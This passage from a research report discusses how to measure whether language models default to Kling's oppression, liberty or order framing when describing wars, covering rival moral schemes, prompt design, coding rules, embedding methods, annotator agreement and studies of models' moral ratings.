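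Brokenism seems less useful for sorting texts than the older proposal, "Bobo versus anti-Bobo". Someone who believes that institutions are beyond repair still needs a moral reason for wanting them gone, and that reason could come from any of the three axes. The older proposal at least identifies who is to blame, though its name is too American for a dispute in Kashmir. A broader version, in which a corrupt elite betrays ordinary people, would also answer Kling's objection, because hardly anyone favours leaders betraying the public. Writing about war often uses this language. "The generals got rich while conscripts died" has victims and villains, so a person with only three labels would probably file it under oppression, even though it is not especially progressive.

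### How the axes compare with other schemes

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt and other psychologists developed, is the best-known alternative. It proposes that people judge right and wrong by care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later addition. Liberals are supposed to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all of them and libertarians care most about liberty. Kling doubts that these differences are as general as they look. He suggests that progressives who care little about loyalty to America may care a great deal about loyalty to their cause, and that people unconcerned with religious purity may be strict about ecology or diet.

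Later research partly agrees with him. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* (Voelkel and Brandt, 2018) reports that how strongly liberals and conservatives endorse a value depends on which group the question is about. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* makes a similar point about sanctity, which conservatives may apply to sex and liberals to pollution. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier version of the research on vulnerability by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, disputes that the foundations are separate mental mechanisms. It cites data in which loyalty and authority correlated at 0.88, which is hard to reconcile with their being distinct.

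The foundations can still be useful without being separate mechanisms. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments from care and fairness could sway people of any politics, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty and purity worked on conservatives. People's answers to questions about the foundations predicted which arguments would sway them. Kling's axes have no comparable result to support them.

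Cultural theory, associated with Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, classifies ways of life by how far outside forces control people and how strongly people belong to a group. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, use the four resulting "cultural stories" to label news articles. In a hierarchical story, social rules and authorities such as governments bind people together. In an egalitarian story, people act collectively against outside control. In an individualistic story, ties are loose and people reject outside control. In a fatalist story, people are at the mercy of forces such as fate or natural disaster. This scheme has an advantage over Kling's because its two questions explain why there are four categories. Kling based his three on American political tribes, which gives no particular reason why there should be only three.

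The third scheme is simpler: the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner hold that people understand immoral acts through a template with two roles, an intentional villain and a suffering victim. Womick and colleagues give the example of a corporate chief executive who burns a child alive, which fits the template perfectly, and that of a teething baby who bites a champion fighter's calloused hand, which hardly fits it. The essay that Kling published draws on this template to assign each axis its fixed roles.

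| | Oppression axis | Liberty axis | Order axis | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Care, fairness | Liberty | Authority, loyalty, sanctity | Care needs no oppressor. The liberty foundation has oppression as its opposite, so it covers parts of two axes. Progressives also appeal to loyalty and sanctity. |
| Cultural theory | Egalitarian | Individualistic | Hierarchical | Solidarity needs no oppressor, and rules need no barbarians. The fatalist story has no axis. |
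| Victim and villain | The marginalized against the powerful | The individual against the state | Civilization against disorder | All three axes use the same template, and either side in a war can fill either role. |

The difference between care and the oppression axis matters most for the rest of this report. "Thousands of children need food" expresses care whether the cause is a drought or a siege. It uses the oppression axis only if the text adds that a more powerful group is keeping the food from them. Several research teams have scored language models on the moral foundations, but a high care score would be weak evidence that a model uses the oppression axis by default.

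The overlap between liberty and oppression is nearly as much of a problem. Under a military occupation, a state restricts where people may go, which is coercion, and often does so to one people for the benefit of another, which is oppression. Most accounts of an occupation could reasonably receive either label or both. Word lists add to the problem. *LLMpedia* (2026), which examines encyclopedia articles written by language models, puts "liberty" and "order" in the same list of conservative words, and "coercion" and "oppression" in a list of words critical of colonialism. Those lists may suit that paper's purpose, but using them to study Kling's axes would merge categories that he separates.

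The axes sometimes merge even in Kling's own material. The essay Kling published begins with a 2026 Supreme Court ruling against a majority-Black congressional district in Louisiana. The progressive in the essay objects that the ruling empowers oppressors. The conservative and the libertarian both reply, in almost the same terms, that the state must not sort citizens by race. Neither mentions barbarism, and without the speakers' names it would be hard to tell which reply belongs to which axis.

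### Frames that none of the axes covers

The Louisiana example also leaves out the question before the court, which was whether the district was constitutional. Kling may be right that nearly any event can be interpreted along each axis, but a description of an event doesn't have to use any of them. Otmakhova and Frermann compare their own scheme with a set of five generic news frames, and morality is only one of the five, alongside others such as economics and human interest. Much of what people write about wars concerns law, aid or military positions. The sentences in the table are invented, but almost any long article about a war contains sentences like them.

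| Frame | Example | Axis it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | "The judges must decide whether the blockade was lawful." | Order, because courts are institutions |
| Humanitarian | "Two million people have no clean water." | Oppression, because there are victims |
| Strategic | "Whoever holds the ridge controls the supply road." | Order, if one army seems to threaten stability |
| Ancient or mutual hatred | "The two peoples have fought over this valley for centuries." | Order, with both sides as barbarians |

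Kling made at least two of these substitutions in his own test. He included under the order axis a passage in which Hanson lists a nearly nuclear Iran, a more nationalist Japan and growing doubts about American security guarantees. Most of that passage is about strategy. He also included Hanson's warning that racial politics could end in "something like the Balkans or Rwanda", which is about mutual hatred. Hanson may have meant both as warnings about civilization. But if alarming foreign news counts as order-axis language by default, any chatbot that writes about nuclear weapons will look conservative.

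Researchers can write rules that keep such things apart. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes instructions for labelling texts about war, which separate an opponent's politics and will to fight from the quality and movements of its forces. It acknowledges that passages mixing the two are hard to classify, and has annotators go by the text's main focus. A similar rule for mutual hatred could place the sentence about the valley on the order axis only if the text contrasted the fighting with civilized institutions or norms. Without that contrast, the sentence is closer to cultural theory's fatalist story, in which nobody is really to blame.

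A study of chatbots would therefore need labels for legal, humanitarian, strategic, mutual-hatred and populist frames as well as Kling's three, and would have to allow more than one label per sentence. It would also need a label for no frame. Otherwise, a chatbot that wrote ten paragraphs about ceasefire terms and food deliveries could appear to have a moral default because of two sentences of moral framing. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan provide a useful precedent. They had two language models place 28 debates on an economic and a social dimension, and let the models mark either dimension as not engaged.

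Each use of an axis needs a second label to show whether the language is sincere, reported or rejected. Gillespie's jokes about tyranny and Hanson's sarcasm about oppression differ from sincere uses, and chatbots constantly report what each side says about the other. Role casting also needs its own label because it has a separate effect on readers. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* describes five experiments in which presenting a person accused of wrongdoing as the real victim changed people's attitudes, including in the case of a police officer who had shot an unarmed civilian. That officer could appear as a victim in a story about disorder or in one about an overbearing state.

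The people who apply the labels should differ in their politics, because Kling's own outlook may have shaped his reading of the columns. There is some reason to expect them to agree. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* found that liberals and conservatives generally gave the same answers about which moral arguments apply to which opinions, even though they differ over which arguments matter. Deciding whether a paragraph about Gaza uses the language of oppression is probably harder, because labelers may also disagree about who the oppressor is.

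## How can a model's default axis be measured?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured a language model's default axis. A researcher would have to combine methods developed for other purposes, and most of those methods have known weaknesses.

*LLMpedia* comes closest to a direct test. Three models wrote about 27,000 encyclopedia articles on the American civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon, in the role of a neutral scientific author, a left-leaning one or a conservative one. A program counted words that signal a political leaning in a sample of the articles. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning author used 5.6 more words like "exploitation" and "plunder" per 1,000 than the conservative author, who favored the language of development. On Babylon, the political differences were not significant. A simple word count can therefore detect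 a change in moral vocabulary when researchers ask a model for one. The comparison does not show how a model writes by default, because every article was written in an assigned role, and even the neutral role was an instruction.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) came closer to measuring unprompted moral language. He had 21 models rate how wrong various acts were, and measured the moral vocabulary of the reasons they gave. But the 116 scenarios were mostly everyday situations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each scenario was also meant to violate one specific moral foundation, so the question already suggested which moral language to use.

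### Choosing disputes and writing prompts

If most of the disputes in a study are between a strong state and a minority, the model will probably use the oppression axis most often, whatever its default. A fairer selection would include disputes that suit each axis, and others where two or three axes fit about equally well. The examples below are suggestions.

| Axis that fits most naturally | Possible disputes |
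|---|---|
| Oppression | Apartheid in South Africa; segregation in the American South |
| Liberty | Military conscription; curfews during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Order | The Islamic State's rule in northern Iraq; gang control of Port-au-Prince |
| Two or three | Kashmir; Gaza; the Hong Kong protests of 2019; the unrest in American cities in 2020 |

The easier cases test whether the model can use all three languages, and whether the people coding its answers notice when it does. Even these cases can fit more than one axis. The Islamic State persecuted the Yazidis, a religious minority, so an account of its rule could reasonably use the oppression axis as well. Evidence of a default would come mainly from the last row of the table. People of different politics would fill in the table differently, so a politically mixed panel should rate how well each axis fits each dispute before anyone sees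 a model's answers.

The prompts should contain no word that belongs to an axis. "Why is India occupying Kashmir?" and "How is India fighting terrorism in Kashmir?" both break this rule, while "What is the dispute over Kashmir about?" is nearly neutral. Event names are harder to keep neutral. Some people call the 1992 violence in Los Angeles a riot and others an uprising, so a prompt might give only the place and dates. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a language model propose pairs of contested terms and then reviewed the pairs themselves. A researcher could make a list of forbidden words in the same way.

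They also found that a model's stance depends on what it is told about the user. When the prompt described the user as liberal, every model with enough usable answers shifted in a liberal direction, and describing the user as conservative had the opposite effect. Each prompt should therefore begin a new conversation, without a stored user profile or memory of earlier chats.

It also helps to word each prompt in several ways. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used several neutral templates to test models on 107 propositions connected with that year's Swedish election. It counted a model as having a "clear tendency" on a proposition if at least half of its responses fell into one category, with refusals counted in the total. A study of the axes could apply this rule by checking whether the same axis leads in at least half of a model's answers about a dispute. That would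 measure how consistent the model is, but a model could be perfectly consistent simply because everyone describes that dispute the same way.

The task also affects the measurement. An explanation leaves the model free to choose what to include. A summary takes part of its frame from the source article, so the obvious comparison is with that article. A headline seldom has room for more than one frame. It may show which frame the model puts first, but because it is a single sentence, its moral load can only be 0 or 1. Averaging results across the three tasks would hide these differences.

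Every dispute should appear in every language in the study. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the political gap between two prompt languages on one topic can narrow or reverse on another, so testing a language on only one war could give a misleading result.

Models also answer the same prompt differently each time. For most of the models, Kirgis averaged ten separate answers to each question. With ten answers per prompt, 24 disputes, three tasks, four wordings and six languages, a researcher would collect 17,280 texts from each model. But answers about the same dispute resemble one another, so a researcher who wants to generalize about disputes has only 24 cases, however many times the model describes each one. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that all 40 of their comparisons of terms and premises were significant in ordinary tests, but two lost significance when the tests allowed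 for similarity within topics.

### Coding the answers

Coders then label the sentences. Asking them "which axis is this?" encourages guessing, so it is probably better to ask narrower questions and derive the axis from the answers.

| Question about the sentence | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does a more powerful group abuse or dominate a weaker one? | Oppression |
| Does someone use force or the threat of it, so that the wrong lies in people's loss of choice? | Liberty |
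| Do people or acts threaten civilized norms or institutions? | Order |
| Is the sentence about law, aid, military strategy or anything else, with none of the above? | No axis |
| Who, if anyone, is the victim, the villain or the hero? | Role casting |
| Does the model assert this itself, or report that a party says it? | Asserted or attributed |

A sentence may be too small a unit for labelling frames. Jumle (2026), in *Clash of the models*, labelled whole paragraphs of web pages about Swiss popular votes, because single sentences were not enough to identify a frame. But a chatbot's paragraph often gives one side's view in one sentence and the other side's in the next, and a single label for the paragraph would not capture both. A reasonable compromise is for coders to read the whole paragraph and then label each sentence.

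Jumle's results also suggest that moral language may be scarce. Of 2,959 paragraphs, about 68% had no frame and only 14 had a morality frame, too few to train a classifier on. Pensions and environmental policy are less heated subjects than war, but a chatbot writing in a calm tone might also produce pages about a war with hardly any axis-coded sentences.

In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) cast roles by identifying an actor who does something to a target, and whether the text presents each of them positively or negatively. In one example, a message condemns President Biden's vaccine mandate as tyranny, with Biden as a negative actor and "we" as a negative target. The roles would work just as well for a war, but the moral label would not, because Islam and Goldwasser file the message under "oppression", the negative end of the liberty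 foundation, while Kling would call it libertarian language. A researcher who used their moral labels would therefore count some of the clearest examples of the liberty axis as oppression.

When Otmakhova and Frermann's annotators identified the main hero, villain and victim in a news article, they ignored characters who had those roles only in a view that the article cited without sharing. This makes sense for an article with a message of its own, but a chatbot's answer may consist almost entirely of cited views. A study of chatbots should therefore record attributed frames separately instead of discarding them.

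Some sentences will still fit two axes. Take this invented one about life under a military occupation:

"Soldiers decide which villagers may cross the checkpoint to reach their fields."

A sentence about soldiers restricting villagers' use of a road, like most accounts of an occupation, could be about liberty or oppression. A coder could ask whether the complaint would be the same if the soldiers and the villagers belonged to the same people. If so, the sentence is about liberty. If the next sentence says that settlers use the same road freely, the complaint is about one group's power over another, and oppression fits better. If the text doesn't show which axis applies, the coder should give the sentence half a point on each. The word "occupation" isn't enough to decide, because it is also a term in international law, and a sentence that only states a territory's legal status uses no axis.

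### A worked example

Suppose a model explains a border war in 12 sentences, of which four use the oppression axis, two the order axis, one the liberty axis and five none.

| | Asserted by the model | Attributed to a party | Total | Axis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppression | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Order | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Liberty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| No axis | – | – | 5 | – |

The moral load is 7/12, or 0.58. The axis shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, because the five sentences without an axis don't count towards them.

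It is also useful to know how evenly the text spreads its moral language. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Each p is an axis share. Dividing H by ln 3, its largest possible value with three axes, gives a number from 0 (only one axis is used) to 1 (all three are used equally). Here H is about 0.96 and ln 3 is about 1.10, so the result is about 0.87. The text is fairly mixed, even though more than half of its moral sentences use one axis.

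The numbers don't support the conclusion that this model's default is oppression, because three of the four oppression sentences only report what one of the parties says. Of the four sentences that the model asserts itself, two use the order frame, more than any other frame. The oppression share also depends on how a single sentence is coded. If the checkpoint sentence is one of the four oppression sentences, splitting it between oppression and liberty would lower the share from 0.57 to 0.50, and assigning it wholly to liberty would lower it to 0.43.

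A single answer reveals almost nothing about a model's default axis, because one axis could easily dominate by chance. If a model picked oppression, liberty or order at random for each of seven sentences, one of the three would get four or more sentences about 52% of the time. Chance would matter much less over hundreds of answers, but the researcher would still need to know what share of oppression language to expect from a writer without a default.

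### Choosing a baseline

The table compares the oppression share of 0.57, here assumed to be the model's average over many answers, with four possible baselines. The numbers are again invented.

| Baseline | Oppression share in the baseline | Model minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between the axes | 0.33 | +0.24 |
| Human reference texts | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Balanced panel | 0.40 | +0.17 |
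| Other models | 0.58 | −0.01 |

An even split across the three axes is the simplest baseline, but it is the hardest to defend because it assumes that the axes fit the disputes equally well. That is true only if the researcher has chosen a set of disputes with that balance.

Human reference texts are a better guide to how people write about the same events. They should cover the same dispute in the same period, at a similar length and in a similar style. An encyclopedia entry probably resembles a chatbot's explanation more than a newspaper column does. The choice of texts can decide the result, though. *FrameAxis* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2020) compared 50,073 news headlines from 572 liberal and conservative American outlets. In headlines about immigration, the conservative outlets wrote more about whether things were legal and put more emphasis on illegality. A baseline drawn mostly from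 conservative outlets would therefore make a model look more liberal, and a mostly liberal baseline would make it look more conservative. Models also learn from such texts in training, so a model could match the newspapers and still seem slanted to a reader who thinks the newspapers are slanted.

A politically balanced panel avoids some of these problems. Panelists could read a plain chronology of a dispute and divide 100 points among the axes by how well each fits, or they could write their own short descriptions for coders to label. The two methods may give different results, since people may write in one moral language while admitting that another fits just as well. A panel of Americans would also be a strange standard for an answer in Hindi about Kashmir. Kirgis compared models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans, and acknowledged that one sample of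 people gives little support for strong conclusions.

Other models are the easiest baseline to use because they can answer the same prompts. Comparing models can show whether one company's model uses more oppression language than another's, but it would miss any default that all the models share. A shared default is quite possible, since the eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested all leaned the same way.

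I would trust a claim about a default only if it held against both human texts and a panel.

If the two disagree, the study should report both differences. One shows whether the model departs from how people usually write, and the other shows whether it departs from what a mixed group of people would consider fitting.

### Measuring axes with word embeddings

Coding thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often turn to methods that work from the words alone. FrameAxis, the method that Kwak and colleagues introduced, begins with a word embedding. This represents every word as a list of numbers, 300 of them in their case, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The list works like a set of coordinates, and the difference between two words is a direction in space. Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News*, built each direction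 from two sets of opposed words instead of a single pair:

A = mean(V⁺) − mean(V⁻)

V⁺ might contain the vectors for "civilization", "law" and "institutions", and V⁻ those for "barbarism", "chaos" and "savagery". The next step is to calculate how closely each word w in a text points along this direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

c(w) = (A · w) / (‖A‖ ‖w‖)

Two averages then describe the whole text, where n(w) is the number of times each word occurs:

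Bias: B = Σ n(w) c(w) / Σ n(w)

Intensity: I = Σ n(w) (c(w) − B₀)² / Σ n(w)

Bias measures which end of the direction a text's words lean towards. Intensity measures how strongly they lean towards either end, relative to B₀, the average bias of the whole collection of texts. If B₀ is 0 and half the words in a text score 0.3 while the other half score −0.3, the bias is 0 because the two halves cancel out, but the intensity is 0.09. If all the words scored 0 instead, both the bias and the intensity would be 0.

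For Kling's axes, intensity matters more than bias, because a writer who praises civilization and one who condemns barbarism are both using the order axis, although their biases have opposite signs. A researcher would build one direction for each axis and compare each intensity with its baseline. To make this comparison, Kwak and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples from the whole collection, each as large as the text in question, and check whether the text's score is unusual among them. The same procedure could use newspaper articles as the collection.

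The hard part is choosing the words. The natural opposite of oppression is liberation, and that of coercion is freedom. Because those two words are used in similar ways, the oppression and liberty directions could turn out nearly the same, so a researcher should calculate the angle between them before using either. Existing moral word lists don't solve the problem. In the lists that Mokhberian and colleagues used, "exploitation" is a violation of purity and "terrorist" a violation of loyalty, but in Kling's scheme "exploitation" would fit more naturally under oppression and "terrorist" under order. Two lists deal specifically with liberty, *LibertyMFD* (2022) and *LML* (2024), but both measure the foundation whose opposite is oppression. *LibertyMFD* also advises caution about using its English list on translated text, because the moral sense of words can differ between languages.

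The method works fairly well within its limits. Mokhberian and colleagues tested it on tweets that people had labelled for moral foundations, and it did about as well as a much more complex representation of the text. It also helped a classifier identify whether a headline came from a liberal or a conservative outlet, with 69% accuracy on immigration and 66% on elections, compared with about 50% for guessing. These results support using the method for moral vocabulary in general, but nobody has tested it on the three axes.

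FrameAxis ignores word order, so its scores don't show who did what to whom. "The army oppressed the villagers" and "the villagers oppressed the army" get identical scores. It also misses negation. Kunjar and colleagues illustrate this weakness of word-based methods with two sentences about supporting and not supporting AI in education, which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. In a chatbot's answer, "these protesters are not barbarians" would count as language about barbarism. Quotation is also a problem because "officials call the rebels terrorists" scores much like a sentence in which the model itself calls them terrorists.

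This can mislead, as one of Kwak and colleagues' example headlines shows. The immigration headline that scored furthest towards "legal", the end that liberal outlets favoured, came from the conservative *National Review* and defended President Trump's immigration order as legal and constitutional.

The subject of a text can distort its score too. In the embedding that Kwak and colleagues used, "food" is much closer to "savory" than to "unsavory", so they removed the word before analysing restaurant reviews. The names of armed groups and disputed territories probably carry similar associations, so a study of conflicts should remove them. Kwak and colleagues say that FrameAxis cannot replace close reading. It is better suited to finding unusual answers in a large set for people to read.

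### How reliably can people and models code frames?

If two people label the same sentences differently, the axis shares depend on who did the labelling. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. When most texts lack a given frame, two coders can agree most of the time just by answering "no". Kunjar and colleagues' results for seven frames in news about mpox show how much difference correcting for chance makes.

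| Coder | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, before discussion | 86% | 0.57 |
| The same two people, after discussion | 95% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without extra training | 81% | 0.46 |

A kappa above 0.6 is commonly considered acceptable. The human coders reached that level only after discussing their disagreements, and Claude did about as well as they had before the discussion. The comparison somewhat favors the human coders, because the models had to match one coder's final labels without having taken part in the discussion. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the frames that the human coders found hard at first were mostly hard for the models too, which suggests that vague definitions were part of the problem. Kling and Usher's disagreement over how to classify insults against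 rural voters suggests that the axes could have the same problem.

Annotators may agree more often when they label the parts of a frame than when they choose the frame directly. Otmakhova and Frermann identified 16 narrative frames in news about climate change, such as the claim that there is no need to act. Two annotators who chose a frame directly from its description agreed on 37% of articles. Two other annotators labelled which character the story focused on, how it treated the conflict and which cultural story it told, and they agreed on all three in 63% of articles. This is the best evidence for coding the axes through narrower questions, but it isn't strong. The test covered only 30 articles, and the second pair were experts on the research team who received articles with the main hero, villain and victim already marked. The first pair had less experience with the scheme. Expertise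 or the marked characters may therefore explain some of the higher agreement.

The evidence is mixed on whether breaking a frame into parts helps models identify it. Otmakhova and Frermann found that models identified the frame better when the prompt included correct labels for the characters and the story's focus. The models' own labels helped less, and weaker models' labels hardly helped. Kunjar and colleagues broke frames into simpler questions for a model to answer and concluded that the gain was too small to be worth the effort.

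Small models label frames poorly on their own. Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, used Mistral-7B to label general news frames in coverage of the Israel-Palestine war, after testing it on about 32,000 articles people had already labelled. In that test, averaged over the frames, about four in ten of its labels were right (precision 0.39), and it found a little under six in ten of the labels people had assigned (recall 0.58). At least one of its labels was correct in 95.7% of articles, but a model that assigns several labels to every article can easily achieve this. For their more specific analysis of war reporting, Kaur and Arora used a larger model and required it to quote the passage behind each label. A study of the axes should do the same, because a person can check a quotation in seconds.

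Errors that favour one axis are more dangerous than random ones. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared labels from several Claude and GPT models with human labels on tweets and Reddit comments. The models were fairly good at telling whether a text had any moral content, but they missed more than half of the texts about loyalty and sanctity, and in the worst cases about 90%. A smaller model trained for the task did better.

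Claude Sonnet 4 found 75% of the tweets that people had labelled as being about care, but only 42% of those about authority. Including the tweets it labelled wrongly, it assigned about 123 care labels for every 100 that people had assigned, and about 71 authority labels for every 100. If a set of texts contained equal amounts of both and the error rates stayed the same, care would appear to lead by about 63% to 37%. Care and authority are not the same as the oppression and order axes, so applying this result to them is an inference. But a judge that made similar errors with the axes could find an oppression default in a model that has none.

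There are reasons not to treat these results as final. Skórski and Landowska counted a text as being about a foundation if any one annotator thought so, which makes a cautious judge appear to miss a lot. Kunjar and colleagues found the opposite problem in open models, which tended to see frames where there were none. A researcher therefore can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction, and has to measure its precision and recall for each axis on sentences that people have coded. It is then possible to correct the totals:

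estimated true number = number of labels × precision / recall

The correction is reliable only if the coded sample resembles the rest of the texts, so each language and each task needs its own sample.

### When the judge shares the default

A model judge could have the same default as the model it is judging. If the judge treats the language of oppression as plain description, it may label "the regime's victims fled north" as having no axis, and the results won't show the default. The judge could also make the opposite error and find its default frame in sentences that don't contain it.

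Otmakhova and Frermann observed something like the second error. The weakest models in their tests, Mixtral and a small Llama model, too often chose environmental activists as the heroes of climate articles and pollution as the villain, although the articles rarely gave them those roles. The models apparently relied on the usual roles in climate stories. A judge reading about a war might likewise cast the stronger army as the villain, whatever the text says.

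Replacing the names of the parties with "Group A" and "Group B" would remove some of these cues, though a judge may still recognize a famous war from its details. A more direct test is an identity swap, in which the researcher exchanges the two parties' names in a sentence and has the judge label both versions. The axis should stay the same and the roles should switch. If the judge finds oppression only when one particular side is the attacker, its labels depend on the parties rather than the language.

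Using judge models from several developers is better than using one, but they may have been trained on much of the same text, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their labels are correct. People with different politics should also code a sample of the responses, without knowing which model wrote each one or how the judge labelled it. If progressive and conservative coders both find more order language than the judge does, the judge is probably undercounting it. If the coders also disagree with each other, the axis may be poorly defined.

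The researcher can also test the judge on texts written to use each of the three languages. A model could write these, but people would have to check them first, because otherwise the judge could be marked wrong for failing to find order language in a text that contained none. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025), human annotators judged whether texts by five models evoked the requested frames. About 90% of GPT-4's texts did, compared with 55% of those by Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the five.

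Finally, the same judge should label the human reference texts and the model's answers. If it misses a third of the order language in both, the two totals will be too low by the same proportion, but the comparison between them will be less affected. This holds only if the judge makes similar errors on both kinds of text. Newspapers tend to put moral language in quotations and chatbots in balanced summaries, so the coders should check the judge's error rates on each.

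## What do tests of moral values and political writing suggest about the default?

Without a direct measurement of which moral frame models use by default, the closest evidence comes from studies with other aims. Some researchers have asked models how wrong various acts are, and others have examined what models write about domestic politics.

Kirgis tested 21 models from six companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). The models rated the 116 everyday scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The American comparison sample had rated the same scenes for a study published in 2015. Kirgis subtracted the average human rating of each scene from the models' rating, then averaged the differences for each moral foundation.

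| Moral foundation | One of the scenes | Models compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Care | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway | Harsher |
| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's exam answers | Harsher |
| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party | Harsher |
| Loyalty | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year | More lenient, by the widest margin |
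| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders | More lenient |
| Sanctity | A man has sex with a frozen chicken and then cooks it | More lenient |

These are differences of degree, since the models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness as people did. Some of the gap on loyalty comes from OpenAI's models, which were especially lenient about it. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. Kirgis based this finding on a chart that reduces the ratings to two dimensions, so the general direction is more reliable than the exact distances. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings than the recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

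### From private wrongs to wars

Kirgis describes the overall pattern as a liberal slant, since American liberals tend to stress care and fairness. If care and fairness go with the oppression axis, the liberty foundation with the liberty axis, and authority, loyalty and sanctity with the order axis, then we should expect a model describing a war to use the oppression and liberty axes more than an average American would, and the order axis less. Because Kirgis's differences are all relative to people, we can't infer whether the model would use oppression or liberty most, or whether it would use order least.

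The match between foundations and axes is the weakest part of this argument. Kling's examples of barbarism are torture and pillage, which are wrong above all because they hurt people. A model that judges harm unusually harshly might use more order language about a massacre, not less. The liberty scene in the table also fits its axis poorly, because it involves no state and many people would call a man who dictates his fiancée's politics oppressive.

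The scenes are also very different from war. Someone who sees little wrong with a girl taking her father's car may still be appalled by a militia that burns down a courthouse. Rating a wrong is a different task from describing a conflict. Kirgis told the model what had happened and asked only how bad it was, whereas explaining the war in Sudan requires choosing which of thousands of events to mention and whom to blame for them.

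Kirgis provides one link between ratings and wording. He measured the moral vocabulary in the models' reasons for their ratings and found that xAI's models used the language of care and fairness less than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which fits the differences in their ratings. But each reason explained a rating the model had just given, so some agreement was likely anyway.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

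The newest models Kirgis tested date from early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated his comparison between models and people using models released in 2026. Several related studies partly overlap with his, but their results don't all agree.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested six models, none newer than Kirgis's, on 90 of the same scenes. All six rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, by between 0.53 points (Grok 3) and 0.93 points (Claude) on the five-point scale. Oliver and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison, so this may not be a replication. People may well show a similar gap, since the loyalty scenes could describe milder offences.

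Each model also had to justify its ratings in a sentence, and these sentences are more direct evidence of its default moral frame. A classifier assigned the reasons for care and fairness violations to the intended foundation about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for loyalty and 32% for sanctity. If those figures are right, models often explain a breach of loyalty or sanctity in other moral terms, or in none. However, the paper also reports that the classifier recovered every foundation at least 88% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figures.

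In a November 2026 study of newer models, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and four other models pairs of scenes and asked which scene was morally worse. Four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking when their answers were averaged over all the pairs. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last, as it did for most people in an earlier human study. Authority was near the bottom, as predicted for the order axis, but sanctity was second or third, ahead of fairness, which does not fit the prediction.

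Wasson and colleagues then checked whether the models had a consistent ranking. If a model judges cruelty worse than betrayal, and betrayal worse than disobedience, it should also judge cruelty worse than disobedience. They divided the scenes into six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total. The model's more probable choices all fit a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but only 8 of those sets had a probability of at least 90% for every choice.

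Swapping which scene came first changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the shared moral hierarchy is a product of averaging.

If the order of two options can move physical harm from the top of a ranking to near the bottom, that seriously weakens any claim that models hold certain values. It matters somewhat less for a default axis, which is an average over many answers. A model could use the oppression axis most often without having a stable ranking of values. But the averaged ranking is then a poor guide to what the model will write about a particular war. Wasson and colleagues also read each choice from the model's first token, before it could reason,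 and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

The average ratings in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) neither confirm nor refute Kirgis's finding that models are lenient about disobedience, though they seem at first to contradict it. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, decided which of two people was morally better, given one act by each. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Acts about authority had the highest average rating in eight models, and acts about sanctity had the lowest in all ten. But the 229 acts included both good and bad deeds, and a higher rating meant that models judged the person who did the act morally better, so the averages depend on how many admirable and how many terrible acts each moral foundation happened to contain.

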